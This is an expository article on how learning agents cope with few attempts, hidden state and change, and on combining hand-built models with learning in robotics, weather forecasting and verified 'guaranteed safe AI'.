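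In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported collecting 800,000 grasp attempts over two months with up to 14 robot arms. Since then, learning on real robots has become much faster. Dreamer taught a four-legged robot to walk in an hour, and in 2022 Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Levine did it in 20 minutes with a carefully tuned model-free method. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robot arms to do precise tasks with almost no failures. Most tasks, such as inserting a computer's memory module, took one to two and a half hours to learn, while fitting a timing belt took about six. A person gave demonstrations at the start and took over whenever the robot was about to make a mistake, so part of the speed came from human help.

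Someone also has to put things back after each attempt. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an agent learn a second policy to do this. While the first policy practises the task, the second estimates how likely it is to get back to the start from the state the next action would lead to. If that likelihood is too low, the second policy takes over before the action happens. The parcel robot would learn to carry the parcel back and shut the door, and would not push a trolley down the stairs. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets. But the agent learns the estimate from experience, so the estimate may be wrong for the first staircase the robot meets.

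For harm, the usual approach is to separate the cost of an action from its reward. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where c is the cost of each step, for example 1 for a collision, and d is the limit. In practice, the agent often maximises r − λc. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost falls below it. Suppose a shortcut is worth 2 extra points but causes a collision one time in ten. With λ = 5, the shortcut is still worth 1.5, so the robot takes it. With λ = 30, it is worth −1, and the robot goes the long way round.

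SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this inside a learned world model, so many of the agent's collisions can happen in the model's predictions instead of in the environment. After training, the agent had almost no collisions in a standard set of simulated navigation tasks. However, the model needs some examples of collisions to learn to predict them. The limit also applies to an average, so with d = 0.01 and γ close to 1, it allows one collision per hundred deliveries. That rate is acceptable if the agent bumps into a wall, but not if it bumps into a child.

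### Language models as training environments

An agent that works on a computer faces the same problem, even though each click is fast. Yang points out that an agent practising in a user's live account could move money or take some other action that nobody can undo.

Slow results also cause a problem because the agent's policy keeps changing while it waits for them. Reinforcement learning usually corrects for this by weighting each old action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Yang notes that this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of updates. If it grows by 5% per update, a result that arrives after 100 updates counts about 130 times as much as a fresh one, so a few old results can dominate the learning.

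One solution is to let a language model play the environment. Its training text describes countless websites, shops and offices, so it can take an agent's action and write what the agent would see next. DreamGym, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, works roughly like this:

1. A language model learns from recorded interactions to reason about what an action does, and then writes the next state and the reward.
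2. It looks up similar past interactions before each answer, to keep its answers consistent.
3. The agent practises on these answers with ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. The system generates new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, agents trained in DreamGym did over 30% better in relative terms than agents trained by other methods. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was practical but resource-intensive, training in DreamGym produced roughly equal results without any new real interactions. Agents that trained first in DreamGym and then in the real environment did better still, and needed far fewer real interactions than usual.

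Also in 2025, Yuetai Li and colleagues trained open models on interactions that a reasoning model had generated. The trained models outperformed GPT-4o on τ²-Bench, a customer service test. However, another language model plays the customer in that test, so the result doesn't show that the training transfers to real customers. A model standing in for a real environment works best where the general pattern is well known, as with a checkout page. It can't account for a particular building locking its doors on Sundays unless someone provides the records.

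### Hidden state and memory

An agent that can't see the whole state can act on its belief about the state. With two possible states, that belief is a single number. Suppose the parcel robot's door is either locked or unlocked, and b is the probability that it is unlocked. Going to the door gives a reward of 10 if it is unlocked and −6 if it is locked, because of the lost time, so the expected reward is 16b − 6. A detour always gives a reward of 4. The robot can also look at the lock from a distance, which reduces its total reward by 1 and gives the right answer 80% of the time.

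In the morning b is 0.5, so going to the door is worth 2 and the detour, worth 4, is better. If the robot looks first and sees "unlocked", b rises to 0.8 and the door is worth 6.8. If it sees "locked", b falls to 0.2 and it takes the detour for 4. Both readings are equally likely, so looking is worth ½ × 6.8 + ½ × 4 − 1 = 4.4. This is more than the detour's 4, so the robot should look first, even though looking doesn't move the parcel. It should look only once, because a second look would lower the expected value.

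By the time the robot reaches the corridor, the lock is out of view. A policy that depends only on the current image can't use what the robot saw earlier, so the best it can do is take the detour for 4. The robot needs to remember b, but not every image, because b contains everything from the past that matters for this decision.

Exact beliefs quickly become too large. Twenty hidden yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and the belief needs a probability for each. World models therefore learn a summary. Zidan and colleagues write it as

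sₜ ~ q(sₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

which means that a network infers the latent state s from all the observations o so far and all earlier actions a. The memory network in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent was an early example. In 2024, Mohammad Reza Samsami and colleagues replaced the memory in DreamerV3 with a network designed for much longer sequences. Their agent did better than people in Memory Maze, a game about remembering where coloured objects are.

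Unlike an exact belief, a learned memory may drop a fact that matters only a thousand steps later, because it keeps what helped with predictions during training. Keller and colleagues suspect this happens in Craftax, where a player has to gather materials long before using them. They trained new policies inside a fixed Dreamer model before letting the agents play for reward. Increasing this practice from 50,000 to 500,000 updates brought no further gain at first and made the agents noticeably worse at learning from real play afterwards. In a simulated walking task, which needs little memory, more practice in the model always helped.

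### Learning after something changes

An agent that counts successes and failures reacts slowly when someone changes the lock. It can react faster by giving recent attempts more weight:

p ← p + α · (o − p)

Here p is the estimated chance that the door opens, and o is 1 if it just opened and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.95, ten failures in a row bring the estimate down to 0.33. But p never settles. For a door that opens 95% of the time, it keeps fluctuating by about 0.05 in either direction. A larger α makes the estimate respond to changes sooner but also makes it less steady.

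For neural networks, the obvious equivalent is to keep training, but this has two problems: catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old knowledge, and loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy reached up to 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The tasks hadn't become harder, but many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything, and its weights had grown large. The researchers saw a similar decline when a simulated four-legged robot had to keep adapting to floors with different friction.

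Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

u ← η · u + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ |w|

where h is the unit's output, the w are its outgoing weights, and η determines how slowly the score changes. At regular intervals, the method gives a few of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. With this change, the network kept learning well through all the tasks. These networks were small by current standards.

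Forgetting has received more attention in large language models. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could previously answer. With ordinary training of all the weights, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. Their method gives the model a large memory and changes only the entries used much more for the new facts than for other text. The score fell by only 11% with this method, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

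Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in 2025 that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained to imitate given answers, even if they learn the new task equally well. They argue that reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour less because it starts from answers the model already gives. In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues applied this idea to learning from demonstrations. The model uses a demonstration to produce its own answer, then learns to give such answers without the demonstration. One model could learn several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

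Most commercial models don't change their weights while they work, so they have to learn from notes and from the record of the task. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measures how agents improve over 12 hours on 134 real-world tasks. The average score follows a curve closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max is 0.55, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. According to this curve, the agent scores about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve, but another twelve hours would add only about two points. The curve doesn't separate what an agent has learned about its environment from the work it has had time to finish.

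Epoch AI separates the two by having models start over. Its agents play Earthborne Rangers, a card game, 10 or 30 times in a row. They have the rulebook, can take notes, and know that only the last fifth of the games will count. Over 30 games, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21, though newer models may do better. Opus 4.8 improved steadily on the tasks in EdgeBench, so it could evidently make progress within a task for hours, but it learned almost nothing useful from one game of Earthborne Rangers to the next.

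## Combining hand-built structure with learning

An agent that gets few attempts can start from what people already know and learn the rest. Weather forecasters and roboticists work this way, and they have measured how much the hand-built part contributes. Some safety researchers want people to write or approve the world model so that it's possible to prove what an AI system will do before it acts.

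### Weather forecasts from equations and from data

Physicists have known the equations for moving air for more than a century. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes, computes how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture change in each box over a few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. HRES, for years the most detailed forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), used boxes about 9 km wide. Many clouds are smaller than that, so modelers add approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the boxes to capture.

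GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains none of these equations. It is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the present state and the one six hours earlier:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁)

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in forty such steps. A state consists of 227 numbers at each of about a million points. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time. It took less than a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour on a supercomputer for HRES.

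A single forecast can't express uncertainty, so forecasters also use ensembles, which in this field are sets of possible futures. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, generates each future from random noise. In 2024 Ilan Price and colleagues reported that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 targets. It took eight minutes on one chip to generate a single 15-day forecast.

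ECMWF now runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. AIFS also predicts where tropical cyclones will go much better, but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF estimates that an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one. Part of that difference comes from AIFS's coarser resolution, which is 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. A second version of AIFS went into service in May 2026, and ECMWF reports that it also forecasts waves and snow cover better than the physics-based model.

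### The physics in the training data

These models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Stations, balloons and satellites measure only some of the atmosphere, so ECMWF runs a physics model forward for a few hours and corrects the result towards the measurements. For a single temperature, the correction is

xₐ = x_b + K · (y − x_b), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here x_b is the physics model's forecast, y is the measurement, and σ_b² and σ_o² are the variances of their errors. If the physics model forecasts 20°C with an error variance of 1, and a satellite measures 22°C with an error variance of 3, then K is 0.25 and the recorded temperature is 20.5°C. Where there are no nearby measurements, the record contains the physics model's value.

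GraphCast therefore learned partly from the output of the kind of model it outperforms. The starting state for each new forecast also comes from the same procedure. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) confirms that most learned forecasts depend on physics models in both ways. This dependence may change, because some new models forecast directly from measurements, as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

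AIFS also has a little physics built in. Its designers restricted its outputs to physically possible values, so it can't predict negative rainfall, for example. These constraints substantially improved its rain forecasts.

### NeuralGCM

Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google went further in 2024 with NeuralGCM, which keeps the equations for large-scale flow and learns the rest:

dx/dt = Φ(x) + Ψ_θ(x)

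Φ is an ordinary physics solver. Ψ is a neural network that processes one column of air at a time and adds the effects of clouds, rain, sunlight and small-scale turbulence. It replaces the approximate formulas for these effects, which were the weakest part of the physics model.

The researchers wrote the solver so that a computer can calculate how each weight in the network affects the forecast several days later. This let them train both parts together on forecasts of up to five days. A network trained separately might predict the effect of clouds well at each step and still make the simulation drift, because each small error changes the flow it receives as input at the next step.

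NeuralGCM's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best learned models up to ten days ahead, and its ensemble was about as accurate as ECMWF's up to 15 days ahead. So the equations gave no clear advantage over a fully learned model in forecasting the next week's weather. They helped in longer simulations. Given sea surface temperatures, NeuralGCM could simulate decades of climate, with realistic numbers and paths of tropical cyclones, using far less computation than a conventional climate model. But some runs became unstable, and the model didn't work for climates much warmer than the present one. The equations for flow still hold in a warmer world, but the network has no data on how clouds behave there.

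### Record heat, cold and wind

A record value lies outside the training data for that place, so it tests whether a model has learned more than past patterns. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. It uses all cases in 2020 in which a temperature or wind speed broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records.

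Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES overall, but HRES was more accurate on records for heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast times. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit.

The way the learned models were trained explains part of this. Suppose a town's July record is 40°C, and the temperature five days from now has a 30% chance of being 42°C and a 70% chance of being 36°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 37.8°C, so a model trained on squared error shouldn't forecast a record. A physics model computes one possible future, which will sometimes be 42°C. It therefore correctly forecasts some records that the learned model misses, but also forecasts some that don't happen.

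Zhang and colleagues measured errors mainly on occasions when a record occurred, which leaves out most false alarms. They repeated the comparison for occasions when a model had forecast a record, and HRES still came first. But in October, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking depends on the measure. They compared all models with the same reference data for 2022, and got these results for heat records:

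| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

HRES scores better when only missed records count. Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, generally scores better on a measure that also counts false alarms and can weight them three times as heavily as misses. A city that opens cooling centres may prefer the errors HRES makes, since an unnecessary opening does little harm. When Biegert and colleagues corrected for how often each model forecasts extremes, they found that the models contained similar amounts of information. An earlier analysis, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found GraphCast ahead of HRES on every type of record after such a correction.

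Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of averaging by comparing ensembles. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records on land were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%. On a score that also counts false alarms, this correction improved forecasts of records by 14%, compared with 21% and 24% for the learned ensembles.

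For heat, then, learned models seem to struggle with records mainly because they are made to produce a single average forecast, not because they lack equations. The evidence is weaker for wind. Aurora missed 90% of wind records, compared with 62% for HRES, but Aurora also gives only a single forecast. Physics could still help where records are scarce. In a press release about the first study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) suggests adding simulated extreme events to the training data and combining learned and physics-based models.

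### Randomised simulators and learned corrections

Robots have no equivalent of ERA5. Nobody has recorded forty years of a robot arm plugging in cables, so roboticists often write a simulator and let the robot practise there. The simulated friction, weights and motor delays will be somewhat wrong. With domain randomisation, the designer changes them in every practice run and looks for the policy that does best on average:

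max over π of E_ξ [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where ξ stands for one random choice of friction, weight, delay and so on. The real world then only has to resemble some of the simulated ones.

Suppose nobody knows how stiff the parcel robot's door is. If the simulated doors need anything from 5 to 50 newtons, a robot without memory has to push hard every time and will slam the light ones. A robot with memory can push gently at first, notice how the door moves and adjust. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand with memory this way, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The hand could turn a real Rubik's cube, but solved the hardest starting positions only 20% of the time. Wide ranges make training slow, and a person still has to think of what to vary. If nobody varies the spring that closes the door, the robot won't be prepared for it.

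Another option is to keep the physics model and learn only its error, or residual:

s′ = f(s, a) + g_θ(s, a)

Here f is the hand-written model and g is a network that learns the difference between its predictions and what happened. Andy Zeng and colleagues used the same idea for actions in TossingBot, a robot that throws objects into boxes. A formula gives the speed needed to throw a ball a distance d at 45 degrees when it lands at the height of release:

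v = √(g · d)

where g is gravity. That is 3.1 m/s for one metre and 4.4 m/s for two. A screwdriver tumbles and leaves the gripper differently, so a network looks at the object and adds a correction to the speed. The robot hit the right box about 85% of the time. It could also throw to places it hadn't practised with, because the formula already accounts for the distance.

In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations in a simulator of their four-legged robot with a neural network, because those equations were inaccurate. They kept the equations for the robot's body, which were accurate. They recorded the real motors for a few minutes and trained the network to predict the force the motors produce. A policy trained in this simulator made the real robot run 25% faster than its previous record.

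A few minutes of recordings were enough because the network had little to learn. But a correction, like the cloud network in NeuralGCM, is reliable only for situations similar to those in its training data. If the formula leaves out something essential, the network may still have to learn nearly everything.

### One real task and thousands of simulated ones

Building a separate simulator for each task takes a lot of engineering. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presents a way to automate part of this work. World Labs, the company co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, acquired the technology with a start-up called SceniX in July. The process has four stages:

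1. The system records the real robot, its cameras, the objects and some demonstrations, and reconstructs the task as a simulation.
2. It carries out the same movements in the simulation and in reality and compares what happens.
3. It creates thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, weights, camera angles and starting positions.
4. A policy practises in these variations, and engineers look for the conditions in which it fails and generate more of them.

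World Labs used no real-world data to train policies for tasks such as routing a power cord around a refrigerator and moving test tubes. Five of the policies each ran on a real robot for an hour without help. World Labs doesn't give success rates for these runs, and an hour isn't long enough to establish the reliability a factory needs. If each attempt took 30 seconds, a policy would make 120 attempts in an hour, and even if all of them succeeded, its true failure rate could still be about 2.5%.

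The simulation also helped in choosing between policies. For a task in which two robot arms pass a cube between them, World Labs tested each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. Versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality. A simulator can rank policies correctly even if its success rates are wrong. In a demonstration on NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* page, the DreamZero robot policy had a success rate of 28% in a similar system and 16% on the real robot.

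### Robot programs assembled from engineered parts

*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which AI agents build the robot's program instead of its simulator. People supply a library of 51 skills, including recognising objects, finding a grip and planning a path around obstacles. Some skills contain neural networks and others are conventional engineering. The agents connect the skills in a graph, so that one skill's output, such as the position of a pan, becomes another's input. They test the program in a physics simulator, find the step that fails and change it. The robot then runs the finished program without the agents.

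The agents' first program for making popcorn succeeded in only 33% of simulated attempts, often because the gripper missed the pan. They changed the method for finding a grip, told the vision skill to look for the handle, and adjusted where the robot puts the pan down. Success rose to 94% in simulation. The results on real robots were:

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Put a requested grocery item in a basket | 25 of 25 |
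| Pack grocery items | 28 of 30 |
| Make popcorn | 18 of 20 |
| Plug in USB-C cables | 121 of 130 |

In a simulated task with two arms lifting and turning crates, the agents' program succeeded in 143 of 150 trials, and an expert's hand-built program succeeded in 148. By comparison, the success rate of π₀.₅, a learned policy, fell from 96% to 20% on a grocery task when the objects changed places. But the GaP robot took about 67 seconds to move one item, and Chen and colleagues say industry expects about seven seconds.

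Results are weaker on harder tasks. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VABAR*, tested six simulated tasks at two levels of difficulty. In all 12 cases, programs that people assembled did better than those that agents assembled from the same skills. For fitting two gears together, the success rates were 100% for people's programs and 70% for agents' programs. For routing a cable around several pegs, they were 47% and 13%. Without either the robotics skills or GaP's set-up, the same language model had a success rate of zero in nine of the 12 cases. The test removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

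Xie and colleagues also ran the human-built programs in a second simulator. On the harder cable-routing task, success fell from 47% to 5%. The simulators differ in their objects, textures and lighting, so a program that works in one may depend on details that differ in the other or in a real factory.

A fixed program also has to deal with every surprise through rules written beforehand. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, instead had GPT-6 Astra control the robot throughout the task, writing short programs as it went and checking the camera after each movement. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight set-ups, which included flipping dice, throwing objects and folding towels. They also compared it with GaP and with ASPIRE, another system in which agents prepare a program in advance:

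| Task | GaP, real robot | ASPIRE, simulation | ASPIRE, real robot | Astra, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs of parts | 0 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 0 of 10 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 0 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Jia and colleagues adapted the two other systems to their own robot, and the original developers might have got better results from them. Still, ASPIRE's programs passed every simulated trial on two of the tasks but usually failed on the real robot, even after the agents had refined them there.

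The general-purpose agent, which Sutton would expect to win here, also relied on engineered parts. Calibrated cameras let Astra convert a point in an image into a position in the room. A conventional program worked out the joint angles for each position and kept the arm within safe limits. Learned parts now handle more of the steps that lead to motor control.

Astra took an average of 37 minutes to assemble the four pairs, at a cost of $16.62, although a version that plans several movements at a time took under eight minutes and cost $3.82. A fixed program has an advantage for a task that a robot repeats all day. Preparing ASPIRE's program for two pairs cost almost $19 in computation, while each Astra run cost $4.47, so a program that worked every time would be cheaper overall from the fifth run onwards.

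The data scientist Ben Lorica concludes in *I changed my mind about world models* (2026) that well-defined industrial tasks don't always need a learned world model. He describes an experiment from Ken Goldberg's group at Berkeley in which an AI model watched a short video of a robot wiping a metal bar and built a simulation of the scene with a physics engine. Other agents then used the simulation to improve the robot's program. In one real trial, the robot knocked the bar over. The simulation's equations were correct, but its value for the bar's mass was wrong, because nobody can reliably tell an object's mass from a video.

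### Guaranteed safe AI

Tests on a real robot can show that a program usually works, but they can't rule out a rare disaster. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose proving that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment, including what is uncertain.
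- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check this proof with a simple program.

The proof can be about probabilities. Let 𝓜 be a set of models that might be correct, and π the system's policy. The verifier then has to establish

Pr(harm | π, M) ≤ ε for every M in 𝓜

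where ε is a limit that people have chosen, such as one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a range of world models, including neural simulators that nobody can read and models that experts have examined in full. A specification about injuries needs a variable that stands for a person, so the latent states of Dreamer or a JEPA would be hard to use. Programs like those that agents write for ARC-AGI-3 are more suitable, since people can read them and a verifier can analyse them.

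ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close, takes its advice from a large table that engineers computed by planning in a hand-built Markov decision process. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues later checked an early version against simple equations of aircraft motion and found situations in which it gave unsafe advice although a safe option existed. Ordinary simulations might never have included those situations.

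In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks another system's actions against a verified model, for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA funded mathematicians and programmers to create a shared language for writing such models, and teams to find practical applications. It also planned to spend £18 million on a new organisation for the machine-learning work, but dropped that plan in late 2025 as general-purpose models improved, and concentrated on the modelling and verification tools. By then the programme had produced theory and early tools but no gatekeeper in everyday use.

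### Can a proof about a model apply to a building?

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody has accurate enough models of people, biology or society. This is a stronger version of McCarthy's qualification problem, because a single missing condition can make a safety proof worthless, whereas a planner can recover from one.

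The simulation lemma's reasoning shows how accurate the model would have to be. Let d be the largest share of probability that the model assigns wrongly in one step. After T steps,

Pr(harm in reality) ≤ Pr(harm in the model) + 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

Suppose a verifier proves that the parcel robot has at most a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone in 1,000 steps. If d is 0.001, which would be excellent for a learned model, the formula guarantees only that the real chance is below about 63%. To keep it below two in a million, d would have to be about one in a billion. Confirming a value that small by experiment could take billions of steps without an unexpected outcome.

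A safety proof can use a model that makes inexact predictions, as long as the real outcome is always among the possibilities the model allows. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts within 0.2 seconds and needs another 0.5 seconds to brake. It travels 0.45 metres before it stops. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, a speed that industrial safety standards assume, covers 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds. If the robot starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.57 metres, it will stop before they meet, whatever the person intends to do.

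This model is easy to inspect, but it makes the robot slow in a busy corridor. It also assumes that people don't run, that the camera detects everyone and that the brakes aren't worn. A program can monitor some of these assumptions and stop the robot when one fails. This doesn't help much when stopping is also dangerous, as with a surgical robot halfway through an operation. Nobody knows how to write a useful list of everything that might happen when an AI system gives advice to millions of people, or how to define harm precisely in that setting.

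Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered such criticism in 2025 by arguing that the approach can begin with limited uses where good models are realistic, and that AI can do much of the work of writing and checking those models. The second argument has become stronger, since AI systems now write long formal proofs and build simulators from videos. An AI system could also search for cases where a model's predictions are wrong, much as agents look for the failing step in a robot program.

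That would make models better, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has taken, such as the mass of Goldberg's metal bar. If the same AI system writes the model and searches for its mistakes, it may overlook the same thing twice. ASPIRE's perfect scores in simulation were misleading, and a proof about those simulations would have been just as misleading. Verified models are therefore most promising for narrow uses, where engineers can state generous limits and measure whether they hold.

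### How much to build in

The amount of data matters because hand-built knowledge is most useful at the start. Suppose a caretaker tells the parcel robot that the door opens on 80% of pushes, and the robot treats this as if it were 20 attempts of its own. After n pushes, of which k succeed, its estimate is

p̂ = (20 × 0.8 + k) / (20 + n)

If the true figure is 50%, the robot will typically estimate 70% after ten pushes and about 53% after 200. The advice can therefore save many attempts if it is right, with little lasting harm if it is wrong. If 80% were a fixed rule instead, the robot could never correct the error, so designers should fix only what they are sure of. A model trained on forty years of weather records can do without equations for air, but Hwangbo and colleagues, who had only a few minutes of motor recordings, still needed the equations for their robot's body.

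Which parts of a system can learn by trial and error depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do. A robot that fails to plug in a cable can try again, so a 93% success rate may be acceptable. If a failure could injure someone, it makes sense to constrain an otherwise learned policy with a simple hand-written limit, such as the stopping distance.

How long the environment will stay the same also matters. Gravity won't change, and the layout of a factory may not change for years, which is why GaP's designers could assume a known workspace. Customer behaviour changes all the time, so either someone has to keep rewriting the rules, as the engineers who maintained XCON did, or the agent has to keep learning.

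Some people need to inspect a model before they can take responsibility for it. An engineer who approves a lift controller must be able to find the rule that keeps the doors shut while the lift is moving, and may accept a slower lift in return. Even a hand-written model can be too large to inspect, since nobody can read a million-line simulator from beginning to end. Keeping the safety-critical part small and separate helps more, because a person can then read and test it on its own.
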